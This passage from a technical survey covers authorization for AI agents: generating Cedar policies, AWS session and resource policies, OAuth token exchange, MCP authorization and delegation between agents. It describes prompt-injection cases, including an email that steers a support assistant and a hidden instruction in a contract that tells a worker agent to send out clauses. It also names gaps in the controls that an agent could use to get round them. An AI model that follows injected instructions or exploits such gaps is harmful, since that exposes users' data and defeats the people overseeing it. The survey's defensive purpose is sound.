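*MiniScope* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses permissions that online services have already defined, such as permission to read a calendar or send mail. It works out which permissions include others and which tool calls each one covers, then selects a minimal set for the task. The user approves these permissions through prompts like those a phone shows when an app requests camera access. This removes one source of error, because no model has to invent a rule. However, its limits on an agent can be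 no finer than the service's own permissions. If a mail service has a single permission for sending, MiniScope cannot limit the recipients. Users may also get so many prompts that they approve them without reading.

### From English to Cedar

Most organizations already have policies in ordinary language, so several groups have tried using models to translate them into formal rules. A tool in AWS's AgentCore drafts Cedar policies from an English description, validates them against the schema, and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

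The English has to be precise, and AWS lists phrases to avoid. "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" gives the translator nothing to test, and "A or B and C" needs brackets because it has two meanings. Better wording cannot fix every vague rule. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says a finance department can set a cap on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

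Even a clear requirement can change slightly when someone writes it as a rule. AWS's own introduction to Cedar states that refunds must be "$500 or less", but the rule below it tests whether the amount is less than 500. Cedar therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The rule is valid and looks sensible, so a reader could easily miss the difference.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how often models make mistakes of this kind. They gave models 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and asked for a Cedar policy in one attempt. A solver then checked each policy against a list of things it had to allow and things it must not allow:

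| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on this task | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training on this task | 99.7% | 48.0% |

One of their examples shows how a valid policy can still be wrong. A company lets its finance managers pay invoices only during business hours and only with approval, except that managers on the company's own network don't need approval. A natural way to write the exception is as a second permit rule for that network. But a Cedar request needs only one matching permit rule, so a manager on the network could also pay invoices at midnight, even though the exception was meant to remove only the approval requirement.

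These results probably understate the models' ability somewhat. A policy counted only if it passed every check, and the two commercial models passed around 70 percent of the individual checks. The checks came from AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, so a model could fail a check because its interpretation of an ambiguous sentence was reasonable but different from AutoCedar's. Still, a policy that passes most of its checks may contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

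AutoCedar tries to settle what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy. It breaks the requirements document into small statements, each with a short Cedar condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects them one by one. It uses the approved statements to calculate a "floor" (what the policy must allow) and a "ceiling" (the most it may allow). A model then drafts the full policy. If the draft allows too much or too little, a solver can return a specific access request that shows the error, and the model tries again.

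In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178, while the same model generating policies directly did so in 132. Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 access requests based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 of them correctly, and direct generation decided 109 correctly. In 46 of AutoCedar's 48 failures, the schema it had built could not express the request.

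Their example of a musician who shares an album shows why the reviewer is essential. The requirements let band members download tracks, but if the schema gives each user a role called "band member", members of every band can download this album. The schema has to connect the track to its album, the album to its band, and the band to its members. If a reviewer approves the wrong schema, no later check will find the mistake, because all the checks use that schema. AutoCedar allows another model to act as the reviewer, which saves time but may mean that no person has confirmed what the policy is supposed to mean. Dickson similarly says of Greenlight that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

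### The medical-records test

Mondl and colleagues at the agent-security company Sondera tried translation on a larger policy, the 88 rules from Hong and colleagues for an agent that reads and updates simulated patient records in the MedAgentBench benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro drafted Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and its list of tools. Cedar's software checked the drafts for errors and contradictions, and a second model checked whether they matched the English policy. The team then replayed recorded runs to see which the new rules would have blocked.

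The following results are for the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record:

| Recorded runs | Runs with an attempted write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, agent sends plain web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary tasks, agent uses dedicated tools | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Ordinary tasks, dedicated tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 (99%) |
| Adversarial tasks, all three set-ups together | 99 | 99 (100%) |

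Mondl and colleagues present these rates as a strength because the generated rules catch violations that the 23 hand-coded ones miss. But in these runs the rules blocked ordinary work almost as often as attacks, and a single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100 percent in every row. On ordinary tasks with dedicated tools, the rules also blocked 94 of the 216 runs without an attempted write, although Mondl and colleagues describe such runs as impossible to block. The study measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, but its design could not measure whether an agent remains useful under them.

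The blocked runs may well have broken the policy. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the assistant to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. Both depend on the same true-or-false value, so they fire together. In a hospital, an agent whose write was refused could ask the doctor to confirm and then try again. The agent in a recorded run can't respond to the refusal, so the effect on users could range from one extra question to an agent that never finishes a task.

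It is also unclear how much of the policy the pipeline translated. According to the main text, it covered "more" than the 23 rules, but the text gives no number. Of the 29 prohibitions that fired in the test, 15 came from the English policy and 14 from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair. Four of the policy's eight sections, such as those on clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, have no Cedar rules because enforcing them would require a program to judge the agent's prose.

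Some Cedar rules also differ in meaning from the English policy. The policy requires the agent to confirm with the user before making a duplicate entry. The recordings contained no such confirmations, so the Cedar rule forbids duplicates altogether. A nurse who took the same reading twice in one session could not record the second. Another rule requires the stated purpose of a request to be "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so the rule checks only that the agent entered the expected value.

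Mondl and colleagues found in field testing that policy authors in high-stakes settings tend to write rules that are too strict. The researchers warn that developers may respond by turning the protection off.

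## Policies attached to the resource

The Cedar rules in AgentCore apply at a gateway, so they do not affect requests that reach the same data by another route. To cover every route, the owner can attach a policy to the data itself. AWS supports policies on both the requester and the resource, and documents in detail how they combine.

Administrators attach an identity-based policy to a user or role to define what that user or role may do. A role is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily. Administrators attach a resource-based policy to a resource, such as a storage bucket, to define who may use it and how. In the access matrix, an identity-based policy is part of a row, and a resource-based policy is part of a column, much like an access control list with conditions.

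However, an identity-based policy is not a capability, because the program has no separate token for each resource. AWS automatically applies the policies of whoever signed the request, so the permissions are ambient and a confused deputy is still possible.

### The parts of a policy

Suppose the shop keeps its order records in a bucket called "orders". A simplified policy on that bucket might read:

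```
Effect:     Allow
Principal:  role/SupportAssistant
Action:     get
Resource:   orders/*
Condition:  request comes from the shop's private network
```

Each statement in an AWS resource-based policy has an effect, which is either "Allow" or "Deny". The principal can be an account, a user, a role or a single session. The action and resource specify which operations on which objects the statement covers, and an optional condition limits when it applies. An identity-based policy has the same parts except the principal, because it applies to the user or role it is attached to. According to AWS, a policy can contain several statements, and one matching "Allow" is enough unless a "Deny" also matches.

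### The order of evaluation

For a request within one account, AWS (2025) describes roughly this sequence:

1. AWS looks for a matching "Deny" in every policy that applies. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
2. It checks any organization-wide limits. Resource control policies cap what anyone may do to the organization's resources, and service control policies cap what the organization's own users and roles may do.
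3. It checks the resource-based policy. An "Allow" here can end the process, depending on which principal the policy lists.
4. If the resource-based policy did not grant the action, it checks the requester's identity-based policies.
5. It checks the permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator can set on a user or role.
6. It checks the session policy, a ceiling that a program can set when it requests temporary credentials for a role.

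Within one AWS account, permission from either the user's identity-based policy or the resource's own policy is usually enough. AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* gives the example of Zhang, who has no identity-based policy but has full access to one resource through that resource's policy. Encryption keys and roles are exceptions because their own policies must allow the requester.

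Permissions boundaries and session policies can limit access but cannot grant it. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary permits three services, none of which manages user accounts. Her only identity-based policy lets her create users. She can't do anything, because her boundary and her policy allow no action in common.

Session policies suit agents because the harness can request fresh credentials for each tool call and narrow them to what that call needs. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends session policies for all agent credentials, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

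### A worked example

Suppose the following policies apply to the support assistant's role and the orders bucket:

- The role's identity-based policy, I, allows list, get and put.
- The bucket's policy, R, allows the role to get and delete.
- A possible permissions boundary, B, allows list and put.
- A possible session policy, S, allows list and get.

| Situation | Rule | What the assistant can do |
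|---|---|---|
| One account, no ceiling | I ∪ R | list, get, put, delete |
| The same, but some policy denies delete | (I ∪ R) minus delete | list, get, put |
| One account, with the boundary | B ∩ (I ∪ R) | list, put |
| One account, with the session policy | S ∩ (I ∪ R) | list, get |
| Role and bucket in different accounts, no ceiling | I ∩ R | get |

The last row differs because AWS evaluates a cross-account request twice, once for each account. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that the requester's account must allow the request under its identity-based policy and any ceilings, and the owner's account must allow it under the resource-based policy. Another company's agent can therefore use the bucket only if both that company and the bucket's owner allow it.

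### A grant that the session policy does not limit

Each time a program takes on a role, AWS creates a session. The session's identifier combines the role's name with a session name that the program chooses, as in "SupportAssistant/ticket-1042". A resource-based policy can list this session as its principal instead of the role. Within one account, the policy then grants access directly to the session, and AWS states that the session policy does not limit that grant.

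If the orders bucket's policy names the session, the rule changes from S ∩ (I ∪ R) to R ∪ (S ∩ I). The assistant can now list, get and delete, even though its session policy leaves out delete. A permissions boundary would not block the deletion unless it contained an explicit "Deny". If the bucket were in another account, the assistant could only get records, because its own account would still have to allow the request.

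Similar gaps exist for two other kinds of grant. AWS notes that boundaries and session policies do not limit a grant from a resource-based policy that lists everyone as the principal and uses a condition to select the role, although they do limit one that lists the role as the principal. A user's boundary also does not limit a grant to that individual user.

AWS's security advice for agents leaves out these cases. It describes a session's permissions as the intersection of the role's policies and the session policy, and states that an agent with the standard read-only session policy can only read. This is wrong if a resource-based policy in the same account gives that session permission to write. The sample code uses a fixed session name, "agent-data-reader", so a grant to that session would apply every time the code ran with the same role.

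A session policy therefore limits only what the role passes to the agent, not everything the agent can do. Before relying on one, an administrator needs to check the account's resource-based policies for grants that name a particular session and for grants that name everyone but use a condition to select the role. Direct grants to sessions may be uncommon, since most sessions are short, but the agent's own configuration would not show them.

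For actions that an agent must never take, an explicit "Deny" is safer than leaving the action out of the list of allowed actions. In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil has a boundary that denies all access to a logs bucket and does not mention the service that stores secrets. He cannot use the bucket even if its policy grants him access, but he can read a secret if the secret's policy grants him access. Organization-wide limits hold in both cases, because AWS applies them before it considers a grant from the resource.

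### Policies on agents and gateways

AgentCore's agents and gateways can have their own resource-based policies. Kamino (2025), in *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support*, noticed the feature in December 2025, when it covered gateways and the runtimes that host agents. In June 2026, AWS extended it to the stores where agents keep information between sessions (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports cross-account access*, 2026).

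Calling a hosted agent involves two resources, the runtime and an endpoint, which is an address for a particular version of the agent. A caller from another account needs an "Allow" in the policies of both. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is inconsistent about callers in the same account. According to its general table, a grant in the resource-based policy is enough, but its rules for runtimes also require one in the caller's identity-based policy. An administrator would have to test which applies.

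AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software company that offers one customer-service agent to two client companies, each with its own AWS account. Example Corp, a retailer, wants its developers and administrators to be able to call the agent from anywhere. AnyCompany, a healthcare business, handles patients' billing questions and requires every call to come from its private network.

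The software company adds an "Allow" for two roles belonging to the retailer, Example Corp, to the policies on the runtime and the endpoint. Example Corp adds a matching "Allow" to those roles in its own account. Its staff can then use their existing credentials, and nobody has to share passwords or create extra roles.

For AnyCompany, each of the two resource policies gets an "Allow" for the company's application role and a "Deny" for the same role whenever the request does not come from the approved network. The "Deny" also matches if the request contains no network identifier, as happens when it arrives over the public internet. The results are as follows:

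| Caller | Network | Caller's own policy | Runtime and endpoint policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example Corp's two roles | Any | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| AnyCompany's application role | Approved private network | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| AnyCompany's application role | Anywhere else | Allow | Deny | Refused |
| A role from an unrelated account | Any | Allow | No match | Refused |

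These policies control who can call the agent and from where, but not what the agent does once it is called. Both clients use the same agent, which by default runs under one role no matter who calls it. If that role can read both clients' records, another control has to stop the agent from giving AnyCompany's billing data to Example Corp's staff.

Callers who log in with OAuth have no AWS role for a policy to list, so the policy must list everyone as its principal. AWS still rejects callers without a valid token before it evaluates the policy. At first, such a policy could distinguish these callers only by network. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, since November 2026 policies on gateways can also check details in the token, including which user it represents and which application requested it.

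### Confused deputies between services

AWS's own services can become confused deputies. In an example from AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a customer uses CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, to save activity logs to a bucket, so the bucket's policy lists CloudTrail as a principal that may write there. But every AWS customer can use CloudTrail, so a stranger who knows the bucket's name could configure it to write the stranger's logs to that bucket. The policy would allow this because it lets CloudTrail write no matter who configured it.

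To prevent this, AWS services include information in their requests about whom they are acting for, and a resource-based policy can check it. The source-account condition requires the service to be acting for a particular account. The narrower source-resource condition can require a particular resource, such as a log configuration or program. Two other conditions can require the account to belong to a particular organization or part of one.

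AWS recommends the same protection for AgentCore gateways. Its example policy lets Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, call the gateway only on behalf of one specified function in one specified account. Without these conditions, another customer's function might also be able to call the gateway.

Outside suppliers create a similar risk. Suppose a cost-monitoring company has access to a role in each customer's account. Role identifiers are not secret, so one customer could give the company the identifier of another customer's role and receive that customer's data. AWS's solution is an external ID, a unique value that the supplier assigns to each customer and sends whenever it requests access for that customer. Each role's policy requires the ID of the customer that owns the role, so a request made for a different customer fails. The check works only if the supplier sends the correct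 ID every time.

These conditions supply some of the information that Tymshare's operating system lacked, but they are too coarse to stop prompt injection. If an email steers an agent running in the approved function, the agent's request still comes from the right function and account.

### What the owner can control

The main strength of a resource-based policy is that the resource's owner does not need to know which agents exist or how other people configured them. In AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a single statement on a bucket denies deletion to all users and roles, including roles with explicit permission to delete. If a developer gives an agent an administrator's credentials by mistake, the agent still cannot delete anything from the bucket while the statement is in place.

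However, attaching policies to resources scatters the rules. Each resource-based policy belongs to one resource, and AWS has no reusable version that an administrator can attach to many. To find out everything one agent can do, an administrator has to read the policies on all the resources the agent might reach. Resource control policies help by setting limits for a whole organization, and since November 2026 they cover AgentCore, but they cannot grant access.

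Separate copies are also easy to get wrong. In AWS's two-client example, the account number in one endpoint policy doesn't match that of the endpoint it is meant to protect. The command that updates a policy replaces the whole document, so an administrator who adds AnyCompany's statements but forgets Example Corp's would remove Example Corp's access.

A resource-based policy can also use little information about why a caller is making a request. The MCP servers that AWS operates add one relevant detail by marking every request they pass on. According to AWS, a policy can use this mark to let a developer delete files directly but refuse the same deletion when it comes through one of these servers.

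Only requests sent by that route carry the mark. AWS warns that an agent with access to a command shell can use the developer's credentials to send AWS requests directly, without the mark. MCP servers that a company runs itself do not add the mark either. Their code can label sessions as agent-driven, but the label is unreliable if that code is wrong or has been tampered with.

Even an accurate mark shows only that a request came through an agent's tools. The support assistant might fetch the record for order 1042 because the customer who placed the order asked about it, or because of instructions in a stranger's email. In both cases the bucket receives a request with the same role, action, record and network.

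## Acting on behalf of a user

The simplest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's login. Suppose Ines, who handles returns at the shop, uses one login for the order system, her mailbox and the payroll site, and the support assistant uses it too. The assistant only needs to look up orders and issue refunds, but it can also read her payslips and delete her mail. A prompt injection could make it do either.

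The logs don't help much afterwards, because every entry names Ines. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) notes that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they would log the user's own. If a $150 refund goes to a stranger, an investigator cannot tell whether Ines or the assistant issued it. This is impersonation, as when Bob gives Carol his password, and South wants delegation to replace it. Agents that click through websites in a browser are the hardest case, because they work inside the user's own session and so bypass any controls that a service has placed on its programming interface.

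### An OAuth grant

OAuth replaces the shared password with a token that covers only part of the user's access. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give a typical use, in which a traveller lets a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline's website, even while the traveller is offline. With the support assistant, a grant works like this:

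1. The assistant's harness generates a random secret and opens Ines's browser at the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The web address includes the assistant's identifier, the permissions it wants and a hash of the secret.
2. Ines logs in there, so the assistant never receives her password. A consent page lists the permissions, and she approves them.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code.
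4. The harness sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
5. The server returns an access token, and sometimes a refresh token for obtaining new ones later.
6. The harness attaches the access token to each request it makes to the order system.

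To get a narrower token, the harness has to ask the authorization server, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it alone.

### Naming the agent in the token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to swap one token for another. The document is RFC 8693, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The harness sends the authorization server a token that represents Ines and, for delegation, a second token that represents the assistant. If the server's policy allows it, the server issues a new token that identifies both. Its contents might be:

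```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud":   "https://orders.shop.example",
  "exp":   1796500000,
  "scope": "orders refunds",
  "sub":   "ines@shop.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-assistant" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token (its audience) and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "scope" field lists the permissions, "sub" (subject) identifies Ines, and "act" (actor) identifies the assistant, so the order system can log both Ines and the assistant. If the harness sends only Ines's token, the assistant is impersonating her, because the server has no actor to record.

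Adding the assistant's name to a token does not narrow the token's permissions. In Jones and colleagues' example of delegation, the user's original token has the scope "status feed", and the new token has the same scope plus an "act" field for an administrator. The order system could refuse some requests because the actor is an assistant, but only if someone has written a rule for that. An impersonation token can still be narrow, since the server may limit its scope, lifetime or number of uses. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes for both kinds, and in one of their examples the new token lasts 60 seconds.

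A narrow token also adds little protection if the agent still holds a broad one. The exchange leaves the original token valid, so a harness that swaps Ines's token for a refund-only version may have both in memory, where a malicious package could read them. It is safer for a separate service to keep the original and give the harness only the narrow token. That service should have to prove its identity at each exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals one token could trade it for others.

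### Scopes and structured permissions

A scope is a short label, such as "files:read", and each service decides what its labels mean. These labels tend to be coarse. A "refunds" label, for example, covers every order and every amount. Creating a label for each order would bring back the problem of too many roles.

A client can also request more access than it needs by combining scopes. Jones and colleagues explain that when a client lists several scopes and several services in one request, it is asking for every scope at every service. Suppose the assistant needs to read orders and delete spam. If it requests "read" and "delete" for both the order system and the mailbox, it is asking for four permissions, including permission to delete orders. Two separate requests would avoid this.

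RFC 9396, an OAuth extension known as Rich Authorization Requests, allows a client to describe a permission with structured data instead of a label. A shop could define a type of permission called "refund" and use it like this:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "1042",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "30.00" }
}
```

The consent page can then show Ines the order and the amount, and the order system can compare both with the refund the assistant attempts. If an email steers the assistant to a different order, the request fails. However, each service has to define its own types and check every field. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification that most agents' tool servers would follow, does not include RFC 9396 in its list of standards.

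South describes a similar scheme for payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs one statement of what they want and another approving a specific purchase. For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the second statement itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

### Tokens for one server or one holder

An agent may connect to dozens of servers, and a hostile one could try to use the tokens it receives to access other servers. To prevent this, RFC 8707 has the client name the server it wants a token for. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to do this. Its servers must reject any token issued for a different server, and they must not pass a client's token on to another service. A token that the assistant sends to a calendar tool then won't work at the order system, as long as the order system checks the token's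 audience.

This does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was meant for. Binding the token to its holder prevents that, as with the certificates in UCAN and zCaps. In OAuth's version, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the authorization server binds the token to the client's public key, and the client signs a fresh proof with the matching private key for every request. According to South, a security profile for banking and other high-risk services already requires tokens bound to their holders. MCP still uses bearer tokens, and its August 2026 roadmap lists finalizing DPoP as future work.

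### The user, the agent and the task

When an agent acts for a user, it should be able to do only what the user may do, the agent may do and the task requires. In other words, its effective permission is the intersection of three sets. Suppose Ines asks the assistant where order 1042 is, and the sets are:

- Ines: U = {read orders, issue refunds, send email}
- The assistant: A = {read orders, issue refunds, read payment records}
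- The task: T = {read orders, read payment records, send email}

U ∩ A ∩ T contains only "read orders". Leaving out any of the three sets adds one permission that the assistant should not have:

| Rule | What the assistant can do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| U ∩ A ∩ T | read orders | Nothing |
| U ∩ A | read orders, issue refunds | An injected instruction could trigger a refund during a delivery query |
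| A ∩ T | read orders, read payment records | Ines could see records that are closed to her |
| U ∩ T | read orders, send email | The assistant could send messages, though the shop allows it only to draft them |

A token can supply the facts for this calculation but doesn't perform it. The "sub" claim identifies the user, the "act" claim identifies the agent, and the scope approximates the task. The order system, or a gateway in front of it, still has to look up what Ines and the assistant may each do. AWS's session policies perform part of the calculation, with the exceptions described earlier.

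The user's share of the calculation often gets lost at the database. Many tools connect to a database through a single account of their own, so the database cannot tell Ines's query from a finance manager's. One solution is to carry an attribute such as her department all the way to the data:

1. The login service puts "department: returns" in Ines's signed token.
2. A gateway checks the signature and attaches the department to the database session.
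3. A rule in the database returns only the rows labelled "returns".

The model plays no part in these steps, so an email cannot persuade it to enter "finance" instead.

Shared agents complicate the rule because the people who read an agent's answer may have fewer permissions than the person who asked. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because she can, so it could reveal them to everyone there. If she can read sales and salary data but another member can read only sales data, the agent should use only sales data. South finds no widely used protocol that supports this. Even an agent that correctly worked out which permissions all the members share could not predict who would join the channel later and read its old answers.

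### Delegation credentials and plain-language limits

South and colleagues propose a more explicit form of delegation for agents that work across many services. Ines would log in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other services, and register the assistant there. The assistant would then carry references to three tokens:

- A user ID token identifies Ines, as in an ordinary login.
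- An agent ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which Ines signs, authorizes the assistant to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and can include an expiry time and limits on what the assistant may do.

This approach uses Ines's signature as evidence that she agreed to let the assistant act for her, whereas token exchange relies on the authorization server's statement that it may. She would need software to manage a signing key.

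Their telemedicine example shows why a service might need information about an agent's limitations. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as a doctor. The record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. An agent ID token could have indicated that the agent cannot process video, and the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review. But this works only if the portal reads that field and acts on it. South and colleagues acknowledge that some limits work only if outside services enforce them, and that an OpenID provider could track which services each agent visits.

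The delegation token also needs limits that a machine can check, but most users would rather state them in plain language. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate the user's words into formal rules for the user to review. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in financial folders. The model turns this into rules that list the project's directories and deny access to a folder called "financials2023". The user corrects the rules if necessary and approves them, and ordinary software then enforces them.

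One recommendation is to base an agent's access rules on resources, such as files and databases, because these are easier to list than everything the agent might do with them. An instruction such as "draft a financial report" can still guide the agent, but the enforceable limit is the set of files it is allowed to open. Even if a prompt injection completely misleads the agent, the agent cannot open files outside that set.

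The translation into rules is the weak point. South and colleagues left testing its reliability to future work, and in a later test by Zhou and colleagues, most of the Cedar policies failed at least one check. Users reviewing the rules can miss small errors, especially in long policies, and an attacker may try to influence the model that writes them. Rules also go out of date. For example, a rule that denies access only to "financials2023" will not protect a folder called "financials2024" that someone creates later.

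### Authorization in MCP

MCP's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, applies OAuth to connections between agents and tool servers. Authorization is optional, and the OAuth rules cover only servers that communicate over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges text directly with the agent gets its credentials from its environment, usually from settings passed to it when it starts. Any code in that server can normally read those credentials.

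The client first sends a web server a request without a token, and the server returns an error that points to a document describing the server. This document identifies the authorization server, and the client can then start an OAuth grant. The error should also list the scopes the request needs. If it lists none, the client requests every scope in the document, so least privilege depends on the server's author keeping the document's list short.

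A client may need more permissions later. If it has only "files:read" and tries to change a file, the server rejects the request and indicates that "files:write" is required. The client then requests the user's approval for a token with both scopes. Combining the scopes lets the client keep permissions it still needs, but permissions then accumulate during a long task. To stay within least privilege, the harness would have to return to a read-only token after making the change.

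Several changes in the July revision deal with clients that use many authorization servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a response identifies the server that issued it, the client must check that this is the server it expected before sending the code from step 3 of the grant. This prevents a "mix-up" attack, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. Clients must also keep the credentials they use with each authorization server separate.

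The revision also discourages dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server. South had criticized this method because it can create large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable developer. The preferred replacement identifies each client by a web address, where the authorization server reads the client's details. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision's authorization changes make established OAuth practice more explicit for MCP and introduce no new ideas.

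Access control still has a gap for agents that work without a user present. According to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap, the protocol's authorization is still built around a person approving access in a browser. The roadmap includes plans for a standard way for servers to recognise agents with their own identities, and it lists token exchange among the planned methods.

The specification also doesn't cover access beyond the MCP server. If a server fetches data from a sales database such as Salesforce, it cannot forward the agent's token and has to obtain a separate credential. South found that this step often relies on custom code. A server that uses one powerful account for all its users could easily become a confused deputy.

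### Standards still in draft

Token exchange is a finished standard, but the rules for applying it to agents are still unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to record whether the actor is an agent or some other program. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from April 2026, intended for the IETF's standards track. The IETF has not approved it, and this first version expired on 1 November 2026.

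South's paper cites other drafts from October 2025. One, also an individual submission, describes how an agent can get a token that identifies both the agent and its user. Another would let companies create and delete agents' accounts across many services, as they already do for employees. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, which lets a company's login system confirm a user's identity to an outside service, had got further, because the IETF's OAuth working group had adopted it as a draft. Even OAuth 2.1, the basis for MCP's authorization, appears in the July specification as a draft.

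### Consent fatigue

The main objection to relying on users' approval is that people stop reading the prompts. South's example is a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent might make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and move money. If each call needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading. But a single broad approval in advance defeats least privilege, because the agent holds every permission it might need.

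The objection is plausible, but the evidence is thin. South and colleagues give no figures for how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. They cite research on alert fatigue in security operations centres, where trained analysts sort through warnings all day, which is rather different from approving an agent's next step. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, reports that repeated prompts are one of the biggest complaints about managing MCP connections in companies. That shows people find the prompts annoying, not that they approve the wrong things.

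South's first remedy is to approve limits instead of individual actions. The analyst could set a maximum budget and a list of campaigns, and the advertising service would enforce both without further prompts. This works well for anything people can count or list, but it does not stop the agent from making a bad choice within the limits.

A second idea is for the user to approve a goal, such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", and for software to work out the permissions it requires. The user answers one meaningful question, but the approval is only as reliable as the software's translation of the goal into permissions, which has all the problems of plain-language rules.

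South and colleagues also suggest prompting the user only for unusual or risky requests. Under a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, such a request can go to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. This suits tasks that last for days, such as setting up accounts for a new employee. Deciding which requests are risky is difficult, and South and colleagues warn that mistakes either bring back the stream of prompts or let a critical action through unnoticed.

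Prompts also need enough detail for the user to judge the request. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a server sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" in the middle of a task, which tells the user how many files would be deleted but not which ones. If the model writes the description, injected text could make a harmful request sound routine. Software outside the model should therefore fill in details such as the file names, or the amount and recipient of a payment, from the tool call.

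South also proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used, which reduces the damage from a mistaken approval. A token that allows ten refunds of up to 200 dollars each cannot cost the shop more than 2,000 dollars, even if nobody notices the problem until the next day.

Companies can also let administrators, rather than individual users, decide which servers employees' agents may use, through an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026. According to Anthropic, when an employee connects Claude to a tool server, Claude sends that server's authorization server a signed statement of the employee's identity from the company's login system and receives an access token. The employee sees no consent page. An administrator probably has more time to examine a server than an employee in the middle of a task, but has to approve it before knowing what any employee will ask the agent to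 do. In terms of the intersection rule, the administrator can set limits for users and agents, but not for the task.

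## Passing authority down a chain of agents

An agent often hands part of its task to another agent, which may hand a smaller part to a third. MCP's authorization rules cover only a client that gets its token on a user's behalf. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol for such handovers, the next agent either reuses the same token, which permits too much, or has no token, which leaves no record of who authorized it.

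Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give an example. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator has a worker agent format the summary. But someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive covenants (clauses that limit what a party may do) to an outside web address before formatting. Three things can go wrong:

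- **Data leaves.** The worker sends the clauses to the outside address.
- **Authority widens.** The worker creates another agent and gives it access that the worker itself lacks.
- **Authority outlives the task.** The user cancels the task, but the worker keeps a working token and uses it later.

Tran-Truong and colleagues trace all three to delegation without attenuation. The worker gets more authority than formatting requires and keeps it for too long.

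### Grants that can only shrink

DelegateGuard, their solution, is a reference monitor that runs outside the model. The harness sends it every tool call, every message between agents, every write to shared memory and every request to create another agent. The monitor keeps a table of grants, each with seven parts. In the contract example, two of the grants might look like this (the depths are illustrative):

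| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | orchestrator | worker |
| Purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format |
| Data labels | contract.confidential | contract.confidential |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | reply to user, internal storage | reply to user |
| Depth (further handovers allowed) | 1 | 0 |
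| Revoked | no | no |

A capability in this system is an unforgeable identifier for one grant, and the monitor records which capability it came from. Like a macaroon, it can only become narrower as agents pass it on. An agent with a parent grant *p* can create a child grant *c* only if all of these hold:

- The purpose of *c* is the same as that of *p* or a subdivision of it.
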